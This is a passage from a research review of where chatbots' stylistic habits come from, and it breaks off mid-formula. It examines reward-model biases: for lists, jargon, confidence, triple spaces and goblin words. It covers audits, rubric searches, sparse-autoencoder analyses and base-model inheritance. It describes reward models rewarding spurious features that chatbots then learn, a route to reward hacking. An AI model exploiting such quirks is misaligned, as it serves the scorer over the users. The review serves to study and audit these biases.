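| Part of the collection | Pairs | Share | What decided the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | 72.6% | Scores from another reward model, ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | GPT-4 |
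| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | People's ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | A rule about refusals |

Liu and colleagues list people as the annotators of WildGuardMix too, but they formed its pairs by rule. If the request was harmful, they marked a refusal as the better answer, and if it was harmless, they marked the refusal as worse. Human judgments of which answer was more helpful therefore decided only about 9 percent of the labels, and models decided 83 percent. (The audited reward models used a later version of the collection, so their exact shares may differ slightly.)

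In the Magpie datasets, a Llama model wrote five answers to each prompt. ArmoRM scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed each pair. If the sample of 2,500 is typical, the 65.5 percent figure mainly describes ArmoRM's scores. ArmoRM may have learned from people earlier to favor lists, but that can't be inferred from the figure. Half of the selected Magpie pairs are math problems, where a step-by-step layout may simply accompany a complete solution.

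The numbers also do not clearly show that reward models magnify the preferences in their training labels. For jargon, the reward models' 47.5 percent is lower than the labels' 54.4 percent. For lists, the reward models' figure is higher, at 89.5 percent against 65.5 percent, but a slight preference could produce that rise. The responses in a training pair differ in many ways, so one with a tidy list can still lose because its explanation is poor. In a counterfactual pair, little else affects the score, so a reward model that gives a list only 0.01 points extra will choose it nearly every time.

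The audit therefore supports the narrower conclusion that reward models trained mostly on other models' labels can favor jargon more than people do, and probably vagueness too. The excess could come from ArmoRM or GPT-4, from errors in learning from their labels, or from the language models that the reward models started as, since Christian and colleagues found that these starting models influence the resulting reward models. To test the effect of human feedback, researchers could have people label the same pairs and train new reward models on those labels. An easier first step would be to recalculate the 65.5 and 54.4 percent figures for the HelpSteer2 pairs alone.

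### A reward model before and after human labels

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of human labels by comparing two versions of a small public reward model. Both were trained on the same three datasets, including human feedback on summaries, but one was also trained on HH-RLHF, which contains 160,800 pairs labeled with crowdworkers' choices.

The researchers chose 19 features, such as helpfulness, eloquence and positive sentiment, and had GPT-4 mark which dialogues had each one. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

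reward = effect of the prompt + sum of (β × feature) + error

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, so its coefficient (β) is the number of points it adds when the other features stay the same. After training on HH-RLHF, the coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The reward model already favored eloquence before it learned from the crowdworkers' choices, which appear to have weakened that preference. This is weak evidence about human feedback in general, because the earlier preference may have come from the people who judged the summaries.

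The later version still disagreed with the human label in 26 percent of the pairs. Some of these labels may be wrong. GPT-4 agreed with the human label 86 percent of the time when the reward model had agreed with it both before and after the extra training, but only 34 percent of the time when the reward model had disagreed both times. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to noisy or ambiguous pairs. The two models could also share a bias that the crowdworkers lacked, and a count of disagreements can't distinguish these explanations.

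### Newer reward models

Later reward models have partly different preferences. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five of them, including three from a newer Skywork series. To test the effect of length, they had each reward model compare a wrong answer to a school math problem with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older reward model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones chose it less often, so a short wrong answer sometimes beat a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected. If a chatbot learned to be too brief from such a reward model, the cause would be this correction rather than raters who liked short answers.

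All five reward models also favored confident answers. When the researchers put a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percent. Hosking and colleagues found a similar preference for confidence in crowdworkers, so this one may have come from human labels. But Fein and colleagues did not test these pairs on people, so they can't say how much of the penalty reflects human preference.

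They also tested whether reward models favor the general manner of a particular language model, without specifying any words or formats. They calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model compared with the median of nine others, and repeated this for ten models. An answer that is unusually probable under Qwen presumably sounds like Qwen. The correlation between this measure and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had positive or negative correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models. At 0.4, a language model's manner would account for about 16 percent of the variation in how the reward model ranked the answers. Some of the correlation could reflect quality, if answers that sound like a strong model also tend to be better. But a reward model that favors one chatbot's manner could also pass it on to another chatbot,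 as preference pairs built from a stronger and a weaker model can.

### OpenAI's search for a written rubric

In March 2026, OpenAI researchers published ARGO, a method for describing a reward model's preferences in words. It searches for a rubric, a set of written criteria, that makes an automated grader choose the same answers as the reward model. Sodhi and colleagues define the best rubric as the one that minimizes

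average of KL(reward model's probability, grader's probability)

where each probability is the chance of preferring the first answer in a pair to the second, and KL is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the reward model gives the first answer an 80 percent chance and the grader also gives it 80 percent, the divergence is zero. If the grader gives it 60 percent, the divergence is 0.09, and if it gives it 30 percent, 0.53. The rubric therefore has to reproduce how strong each preference is as well as its direction.

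The search uses reinforcement learning and repeats four steps. A language model writes candidate rubrics. A separate grader applies each rubric to a set of answer pairs, and the rubric's score is its agreement with the reward model. Training then makes the first model more likely to write rubrics like the high-scoring ones. The system then reviews what did and didn't work and rewrites the instructions for the next attempt.

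Sodhi and colleagues used ARGO to produce a rubric for each of their two reward models, one trained on the preferences of ordinary users and the other on those of policy experts. The users' rubric ranks relevance and concrete results, such as code or a list of names, above accuracy, and rewards these results "even if minor inaccuracies" are present. It also rewards matching the user's tone, sounding warm or confident, and using unusual phrasing where that adds something. The experts' rubric penalizes menus of options, unrequested tips that overshadow the answer, and approval that doesn't fit the context. It favors refusals under 60 words.

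A chatbot trained only on the users' reward model might therefore become chattier and more confident than one trained only on the experts' reward model. OpenAI could ask both groups to judge the same pairs of responses to find out how much of the difference comes from who is judging.

For the ordinary users, rubrics trained on the reward model's choices were about 76 percent accurate, while rubrics trained on the users' original choices were about 64 percent accurate. The researchers attribute this to the reward model smoothing over inconsistencies in people's choices, which makes its choices easier to learn. They don't say clearly whether they checked both kinds of rubric against the reward model or each against its own labels. If they checked both against the reward model, rubrics trained on its choices had an obvious advantage. Either way, the gap doesn't show that the reward model's choices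 reflect the users' preferences better than the users' own choices do. Smoothing can remove random noise, but it can also remove the preferences of a minority, such as annotators who prefer paragraphs to bullet points.

At 76 percent accuracy, the rubric still gets about one choice in four wrong. Sodhi and colleagues warn that one rubric for a whole domain may be too coarse, since a good sales report and a good legal document have little in common. They also don't know whether training a chatbot with a rubric that omits an unwanted criterion would remove the habit without causing new problems.

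The grader's own preferences could be another limitation. If the grader already prefers lists, a rubric can reproduce the reward model's preference for lists without mentioning them. This risk may have grown during the search for the experts' rubric, because early rubrics had strict rules, such as a cap on the score of responses with invented citations, while later ones dropped most of these rules and left more to the grader's judgment. Rerunning ARGO with a different grader would show which criteria depend on the grader.

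OpenAI also used ARGO on a reward model for web pages. In one example, the model scored a page with some broken buttons above one with a worse layout. It was trained on raters' comparisons of how pages looked, so it may have learned their taste correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat its score as a measure of the whole page.

### Reading a reward model's internal features

Researchers can also study a reward model's internal activity rather than compare its choices. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) examined a reward model with about 7 billion parameters trained on HH-RLHF. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that Movva and colleagues later applied to preference data, to break the model's internal activity into 32,000 features at each of six layers. They then removed features one at a time to see how the score changed.

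Some of the features were superficial. The score of "France's capital is Paris" rose when the researchers surrounded it with "Thank you" and "No problem!", and a reply that told the user "you're right" also scored higher. Web links and the phrase "I don't know" lowered the score. In one real answer, removing the feature for "I don't know" raised the reward from 4.79 to 6.02. The researchers could usually explain only part of a score difference this way, because other features also contributed.

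A reader of the post then counted some of the same strings in the HH-RLHF training pairs. In 1,139 pairs, only one of the two answers contained a web link, and the crowdworkers chose that answer in 199 (17 percent). In 395 pairs, only one contained "I don't know", and they chose it in 165 (42 percent). The reward model's penalties for both therefore had some basis in human choices. An early chatbot may often have invented links, and the crowdworkers may have been rejecting those. If so, the reward model's error was to penalize every link instead of only the bad ones.

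This simple count takes almost no effort and answers a question that the internal audit alone could not. It is possible only because the preference data is public, unlike OpenAI's.

Researchers can also build a reward model whose scores are easier to explain. In the design that Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, propose, the score is a weighted sum of sparse features:

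reward = sum of (strength of feature × weight of feature)

An auditor can see how much each feature added to a score. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, including the final boxed answers of math problems. GPT-4o wrote that description after seeing text that activated the feature, so the description is a guess, although the weight is exact. These researchers trained their model on the Skywork collection too, so most of the preferences their method explains also came from another model's scores.

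### Finding a habit that nobody has named

Bharadwaj, Fein and Revel and their colleagues mostly tested features they had chosen in advance. None of their lists included mythical creatures, so none of those tests could have found a reward for mentioning goblins. OpenAI began its search only after a researcher noticed the words in ChatGPT's answers. To catch such a habit earlier, an audit would need a way to identify features to test without relying on researchers to list them first.

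Movva and colleagues used autoencoders to find features in preference data before looking at the labels. The features show which preferences a dataset can measure, and the labels show which of those preferences people expressed. In PRISM, which collected answers from 21 models, the answers to a prompt differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, one model, instructed to express diverse values, wrote all the answers, and they differed more in content.

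The features also reveal associations that a reward model could overgeneralize. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. The examples suggest that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. General hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, since 75 percent of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. A reward model might still learn to penalize sustainability even when users want to know about it.

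With 32 features per dataset, this method is good at finding common differences. When the researchers used the features to predict people's choices, the predictions improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as an ordinary reward model's did. But the method would probably miss goblins, because the features the researchers highlight occur in 4 to 45 percent of pairs, and they removed coding questions, which contained many of the goblins.

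In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched a reward model directly for biases. They collected answers and their scores, and had a language model suggest features that were more common in the high-scoring answers. Other models then rewrote answers to add or remove each feature. The researchers kept the features that raised the reward most and that Claude, acting as judge, judged least favorably. They then generated variations on those features and repeated the process.

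The search found 17 candidate biases in 7 of the 20 topics searched, and 10 of them held up on new questions. The strangest was that a leading Skywork reward model gave higher scores to answers about politics when they had three spaces between words. After one sampled answer contained a typing error, the search tried spelling mistakes and then repeated words, neither of which raised the score, before trying extra spaces. Nobody would probably have put triple spaces on a list of features to test, so this is good evidence that an open-ended search can find unforeseen preferences.

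The same experiments show that an audit can miss a preference if it tests the wrong prompts. Lists changed the reward by only 0.02 points on a broad mixture of prompts, but added 2.30 points when users asked for a how-to guide. Similarly, a reward for goblins might appear only when the Nerdy prompt is present.

Wang and colleagues also tested what the search misses by adding artificial rewards for headings, lists and openings like "Sure". The language model suggested the right feature most reliably when a fair share of the sampled answers had it and a fair share did not. It could not suggest a feature that no sampled answer contained, although later variations might still reach one. If goblins occurred in 1 of every 1,000 answers, a sample of 500 would contain none about 61 percent of the time. If the Nerdy prompt raised the rate to 2 in 100, the sample would contain about ten. But the search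 would count goblins as a bias only if Claude preferred answers without them. The method looks for disagreement between two models, so it can't find a preference that both models share, or show whether people share it.

Rarity limits the other open-ended methods too. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes explanations for scored pairs and uses counterfactuals to filter them. It found six suspect preferences from 50 pairs, including one for polished or prestigious language, but 50 ordinary pairs would almost certainly not mention a goblin. ARGO would have difficulty even with a large sample. If 1 in 1,000 answers mentions a goblin, only about 2 pairs in 1,000 have a goblin in just one answer, so adding goblins to the rubric could improve its accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Riggs and Brinkmann looked only at the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, so they would miss a word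 that earned a small but regular bonus.

A developer could instead extend the comparison that OpenAI made for "goblin" to every word in its own rollouts, separately for each reward signal and system prompt. A test of 50,000 words with a 1 percent false positive rate would flag about 500 by chance, so the developer would have to check the flagged words on new rollouts. Counterfactual pairs could then show whether the reward favored the remaining words themselves or the kind of answer in which they appeared.

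## Reward models trained on the same preferences from different base models

When a reward model favors a certain word, the preference may come from its labels or from the base model it was trained from. Researchers can test this by training several reward models on the same labels from different base models. If the reward models have different preferences, the labels alone can't explain the difference.

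In a 2026 study, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on the same preferences from different base models, the cleanest test so far of how pretraining influences a reward model. They mainly compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families.

### Scoring every one-word answer

The method comes from the group's earlier work. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading public reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because they scored every token, they did not have to guess in advance which words to test. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2 about 256,000, so a complete search is practical for one-token answers but not for longer ones.

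One developer trained a Gemma and a Llama reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma model gave its highest score to "LOVE" and the Llama model to "freedom".

The base model on its own accounted for about 27 percent of the variation in how similar the ten reward models' rankings were. Its contribution became very small once the researchers also considered each model's rank on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. But the two factors are hard to separate, because the three highest-ranked models were all built on Gemma and six of the other seven on Llama.

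The earlier study also found that many of the reward models gave higher scores to common English words. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the effect remained in five of the ten models for "greatest" and eight for "worst", but only two for "best". They suspect that this preference comes from pretraining. If so, a reward model could favor familiar wording even if raters had none of the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues describe.

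### Freedom and love

For the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues used a dictionary that psychologists compiled to measure two broad kinds of values. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. The researchers asked the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

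When the question was about the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The effect sizes were moderate, between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings in both groups followed bell curves, a random ranking from the higher group would be above a random ranking from the lower group about 61 percent of the time.

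The difference is also relative, since both groups of models favored communion words such as "love" over agency words. The ten highest-scoring answers of a Llama reward model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words on average, compared with 5 and 0 for a Gemma reward model.

These ten models differ in size, developer and training data as well as in starting model. To trace the difference further back, the researchers measured the probability of the same words as answers in small Llama and Gemma language models that had never been reward models. They found the same pattern in both the post-trained and the pretrained-only versions. The pretrained-only result matters because reward models generally start from post-trained versions, which Meta and Google may already have shaped with human feedback.

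The researchers also looked for the largest differences between the post-trained Llama and Gemma models across their shared vocabulary. They gave each token the score

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is its probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The first factor keeps out junk tokens that neither model would ever write. "Freedom" had the highest score, so it was the answer most characteristic of Llama. The most characteristic of the smallest Gemma model was the pair of asterisks that begins bold text, followed by "Love". In the two larger Gemma models, the difference in bold type almost disappeared, while the difference in "Love" grew. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models. In this one comparison, the difference in values was consistent across a model family and the difference in formatting was not.

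### How far preference training closed the gap

For the controlled part of the study, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from two small, already post-trained models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical settings and data. One dataset was the Skywork collection of about 77,000 preference pairs, and the others were samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback. They saved the models every 1,000 steps and repeated the vocabulary search on each saved version.

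With the Skywork data, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved versions, and then stabilized without closing. The models moved toward each other. The Gemma model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama model came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower. The labels therefore changed the inherited preferences without replacing them.

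More data reduced the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models, though the researchers estimate that mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. But a reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and its gap with Llama persisted at the largest quantity of data they tried. With the Skywork data, that gap may have widened during training. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but that developer had used a method designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write, which may also preserve its preferences.

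The figure of 100,000 comes from two small starting models and one pair of values, apparently with a single training run for each combination, so it isn't a reliable general threshold. A preference that few of the labels bear on, such as one for goblins, could last longer.

### Human labels and random seeds

These results mean that a biased reward model is not evidence of biased raters. If two reward models learn from the same labels and one scores "freedom" above "love" while the other does the reverse, at least one of them must rank the words differently from the people or models that supplied the labels. The same reasoning applies to human labels, but the study doesn't demonstrate it for human feedback because the Skywork labels came mostly from other models.

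An older Google experiment, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), used human labels and measured a habit of style. The researchers pretrained the same small language model five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the parameters' initial values and which sample of a large web collection the model is trained on. They then trained reward models from all five on the same human preferences about helpfulness. The reward models were almost equally accurate on new pairs from the same data. But when two of them with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time.

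The researchers then used the reward models to train a chatbot. With three of the five, the share of its answers that contained a list rose to about 50 percent. In the human preference data, lists appeared in about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so raters showed no overall preference for them.

This is unusually direct evidence that a stylistic habit can come from the reward model rather than the raters. It doesn't show that the pretraining text contained too many lists, since all five models used the same text. A different seed was apparently enough to change what the reward model learned from the same labels, although chance in the reinforcement learning runs may also have contributed. Eisenstein and colleagues averaged the five reward models' scores, but the chatbot still reached about 50 percent because the average kept the preference most of them shared.

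Inherited preferences could become more widespread if many developers choose the same base model. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), Llama 3 models were the base models for half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024. If these reward models were trained with different raters but all inherited a preference for the same phrase from Llama, that preference could be mistaken for a universal human taste.

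The starting model can also affect a chatbot's style in two ways, directly and through the reward model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that chatbots perform significantly worse after reinforcement learning when the chatbot and the reward model start from different models, which gives developers a reason to start both from the same one. A phrase that this model favors may then be more common before reinforcement learning and better rewarded during it, and these two effects multiply.

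### Whether style is inherited as strongly as values

Christian and colleagues suggest that it may not be. They write that preference training effectively addresses style and tone, in contrast to values, but they did not test this. Their experiments used one-word answers to questions about values, so they provide little evidence about whether a reward model favors headings, hedges or goblins in a page of advice.

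The 2026 audit by Fein and colleagues included two reward models trained with the Skywork developers' newer process, one starting from Llama and the other from Qwen. It also included a reward model that the Allen Institute built on Llama with different data and methods. Comparing the two Skywork models gives a rough test of the starting model's effect, and comparing the two Llama models does the same for the data and methods.

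| Measure | Skywork, from Llama 8B | Skywork, from Qwen 8B | Allen Institute, from Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is padded (points) | 7.5 | 13.9 | 25.0 |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer opens with a hedge (points) | 27.1 | 23.1 | 22.6 |
| Correlation of reward with the manner of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Correlation of reward with the manner of Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.12 |
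| Correlation of reward with the manner of Llama 2 7B | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.01 |

The data and methods made a larger difference than the starting model for padding, and about the same difference for hedging. Across the ten language models whose style the audit covered, changing the starting model from Llama to Qwen shifted the correlations by an average of 0.05, while changing the data and methods shifted them by 0.09. Even changing from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to one with 0.6 billion shifted them by 0.08.

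The Skywork reward model built on Qwen3 8B had a correlation of 0.17 with the manner of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.06 with that of Qwen3 8B, so the reward models did not simply favor the manner of the model they came from. These figures fit the view that preference training influences style more than values, but they come from single models, and the two Llama models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the labels.

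*RMGAP* (2026) measures whether a reward model picks the answer in the style a user asked for, which is not the same as preferring that style when nobody has asked for it. The Skywork model built on Qwen scored 70.0 and the one built on Llama scored 68.0. An older Skywork model, also built on Llama, scored 64.7, so here too the newer training process made somewhat more difference than the starting model.

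*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined the finished chatbots and found a stronger influence of the starting model. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models on two preference datasets, one labeled by people and one by models, using two training methods, for a total of eight combinations. In a typical test, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star, and the model chooses what to tell the baker from eight options such as "amazing" or "not amazing". From these choices the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both.

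Training on the human-labeled data increased the weight on kindness in both families. But Qwen remained more informative than Llama with either dataset, and the researchers conclude that the starting model may matter more than the feedback. Politeness is closer to style than a choice between freedom and love is, but picking from eight options is still very different from writing freely. Only the four DPO runs allow a direct comparison of the labels, because the other four all used the same reward model. The design also can't separate the starting model's effect on the reward from its effect on how the chatbot wrote before preference training.

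### An experiment for creature metaphors

An easy first test could use the reward models that Christian and colleagues released, including versions saved during training. Researchers could score several hundred pieces of debugging advice, each written once with "goblin" and once with "bug", with and without OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. If the Llama, Gemma and Qwen reward models differed in how much they favored "goblin" at both the start and end of training, the difference would be inherited from the base models. If they all came to favor "goblin" only during training, the labels would be the more likely cause.

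Researchers would have to train each chatbot with each reward model to find out how such a preference affects a chatbot. They could give two pretrained models, A and B, the same SFT, and then train a reward model from each on the same human labels. In the invented example below, chatbot A begins with 2 goblins per 1,000 answers and chatbot B with 0.5. Training with reward model A multiplies the odds of a goblin by 10, and training with reward model B by 3.

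| Goblins per 1,000 answers after training | Reward model from A | Reward model from B |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot from A | 20 | 6 |
| Chatbot from B | 5 | 1.5 |

Differences between the columns come from what the reward models inherited from their base models, and differences between the rows come from what the chatbots inherited from theirs. If the columns matched and goblins still became more common, the shared labels or some other shared part of the training would be responsible. Researchers could then have different people label the same pairs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses a similar swap to study cognitive biases, giving different pretrained models each other's instruction data and checking whether a bias depends on the data or on the pretrained model.

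The mixed combinations are awkward for reinforcement learning when the two models divide text into tokens differently. A simpler version would have each chatbot write 64 answers to a question and then select the one each reward model scores highest, since a reward model can score any finished text. Each combination would also need several random seeds, given how much the seed mattered in the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues.

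Even this experiment would show only that something about A or B made goblins more likely. To test whether the pretraining text was responsible, researchers would have to pretrain small models with and without fantasy fiction, keep everything else the same, and repeat the comparison.

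## Comparisons of open models after each training stage

Swapping the base model shows how much a habit depends on pretraining, but it requires new training runs. Some developers release a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each training stage. Without training anything new, researchers can give every checkpoint the same prompts and see at which stage a habit becomes more common. Juzek and Ward compared only two checkpoints, Llama Base and Llama Instruct, so they couldn't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

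*Represented but misread* (2026) describes several models that allow a finer comparison. OLMo 2 7B, from the Allen Institute, has a base version and versions saved after SFT, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Apertus 1.5 8B goes through reinforcement learning before DPO. Olmo 3 7B has three lines of training from one base model: Think, for step-by-step reasoning; Instruct, for conversation; and RL-Zero, which skips SFT. Many researchers also use Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute built on Meta's Llama 3.1.

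### "Not X, but Y" in Mandarin

Readers of English and Chinese both complain that chatbots keep denying one thing to assert another. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin form, *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), in *Not X, but When*. In one example, a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title denies that the title is just about finally winning, although nobody had suggested it was.

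The researchers gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to five commercial models and to 12 open checkpoints with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The commercial models used the construction 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.942 times in a collection of human writing. The human figure is based on only 38 uses, and the people were answering different prompts. The open checkpoints ranged from 0 to 1.41, and ten of the 12 were below 0.5, so most used the construction less than people did.

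Within each family, the construction still became more common after each stage of training. The table gives the change in uses per 10,000 characters, including punctuation and spaces.

| Family | From base to SFT | From SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | +0.015 | no DPO checkpoint |
| Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 | +0.019 | +0.154 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.077 | +0.124 |
| MiMo | +0.131 | no DPO checkpoint |
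| InternLM2 | +0.165 | no DPO checkpoint |

If a rise and a fall were equally likely, all seven changes would be rises less than 1 percent of the time. But the changes are tiny. The DPO increase in Tülu 3 is one extra use in about 65,000 characters, while the commercial models' rates on the same measure were between 1.10 and 3.13. A few unusual answers can also affect the results. When Peng and colleagues left out answers cut off at the length limit, OLMo 2's rise at SFT became a fall. Much of MiMo's rate came from answers that repeated themselves.

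To find out what might have caused the rise at DPO, the researchers searched the preference data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2.

| Preference data | Pairs | Chosen answers with the construction | Rejected answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 271,958 | 86 | 75 |
| OLMo 2 | 376,910 | 253 | 200 |

The construction was more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, by 14.7 percent for Tülu 3 and 26.5 percent for OLMo 2. The Tülu 3 difference is 11 answers, and randomly dividing the 161 answers would produce a gap at least that large about 40 percent of the time. The OLMo 2 difference is harder to attribute to chance, but the two datasets aren't independent, because OLMo 2's contains nearly all of Tülu 3's prompts.

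Longer answers are also more likely to contain any given phrase. After Peng and colleagues adjusted for length and the share of Chinese text, answers with the construction had 0.95 times the odds of being chosen as answers without it in the Tülu 3 data, and 1.04 times the odds in the OLMo 2 data. Both estimates are consistent with no effect, so the labels provide little evidence of a preference for the construction itself. DPO could still have made it more common by favoring longer answers, a more emphatic style, or the English equivalent, which the researchers didn't count.

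Peng and colleagues found a clearer preference in models that score answers. They edited chatbots' answers to reverse the order ("Y, not X") or to keep only Y, then had five public reward models score the versions. Three usually scored the original order higher than the reversed one, even when the context gave no reason to deny X. When another model had rated both versions equal in general quality, these three still scored the original higher in 73 to 78 percent of comparisons that weren't ties. A fourth showed little preference, and the fifth favored the reversed order. Two automated graders preferred the original to the version with only Y, though GPT-6.1 did so only slightly. Models that label preference data could therefore encourage the construction. The researchers did not ask people to choose between the same versions, so the results don't show whether human raters would also encourage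 it.

The construction is often useful, and a model that never used it would write worse. With Claude's help, the researchers sorted 307 of the commercial models' uses by whether the context called for a correction. Just over half were correct but unnecessary, compared with a third of 33 human uses. Nobody has sorted the open checkpoints' uses this way, so it is unclear whether their small increases came from useful or unnecessary uses.

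The English version of the habit is harder to trace to a particular training stage. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes it partly to preference tuning, but only by analogy with Juzek and Ward's research on single words. The paper compares human writing with the output of finished chatbots and does not include a base model.

### Em dashes and metaphors

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026), a small study by an independent researcher, counts em dashes in essays that two versions of Llama 3.1 8B wrote on ten everyday topics. The base model used 4 em dashes in 8,186 words, and Instruct used none in 9,241. The difference could be chance, because if both versions used em dashes at the same rate, all four would appear in the base model's text about 5 percent of the time.

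Freeburg also tested finished models. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, and GPT-5.4 used 1.4. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. Freeburg proposes that models acquire a weak tendency to use em dashes from markdown text, which uses dashes as dividers, and that human feedback then amplifies or suppresses it. The large differences between companies suggest that something other than ordinary web text matters. But the companies also differ in their example answers and pretraining data, and no checkpoint isolates the effect of feedback.

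In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) studied metaphors by comparing training stages and experimenting with SFT data. They first sampled answers from Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, 50 for each of 100 open-ended prompts. For most prompts, a model's answers already read as paraphrases of each other after SFT. DPO and reinforcement learning made them only a little more similar, although bold type became more common by the end.

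This could mean that SFT creates the sameness or that it reveals preferences already present in the base model. To separate the two, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 ordinary examples plus 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they would test. The fine-tuned model still had a favorite comparison for four of the five topics; for example, it usually compared time to a river. The model learned the format from the 30 metaphors, but its favorites apparently came from pretraining.

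They then added a single metaphor for each topic and trained the model again. When the added metaphor used the comparison that the model already favored, that comparison appeared in 48 to 92 percent of the model's new metaphors, depending on the topic. When the added metaphor used the model's sixth most common comparison, the figure was 1 to 12 percent. When it used a strange comparison, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not adopt it and still described time as a river in 48 of 100 answers.

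Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a metaphor but not introduce one. Their results suggest a weaker conclusion, because their strange metaphor for time did take hold when they repeated it five to seven times, in under 1 percent of the training examples. A goblin in debugging advice is similarly strange, so one stray example would probably have little effect, but OpenAI found many creature words in GPT-5.5's SFT data.

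### Variety within and between models

Researchers have studied loss of variety more thoroughly than the use of any particular phrase. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the three lines of Olmo 3 7B across 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, code and contested questions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, converted each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between these lists. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

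| Line of training | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct end up with similar diversity, but they lose it at different stages. Think's SFT answers came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider mixture that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference at SFT to this data. The comparison isn't quite clean, though, because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT model and increased its diversity from 38 to 62 percent of the base model's level.

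RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, so reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily reduce it. But RL-Zero was also much weaker at writing stories, beating the base model only about half the time, while the other two lines won more than 97 percent of such comparisons. Some loss of variety is an improvement, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38 percent of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, compared with 83 percent on a test of following instructions.

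These figures measure variety of meaning and are a poor guide to variety of wording. In Think's stories, variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A model could tell the same story repeatedly without overusing any particular word.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, looked instead at how many plausible next tokens a model has to choose from. Their measure, the branching factor, is

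branching factor = exp(average entropy per token)

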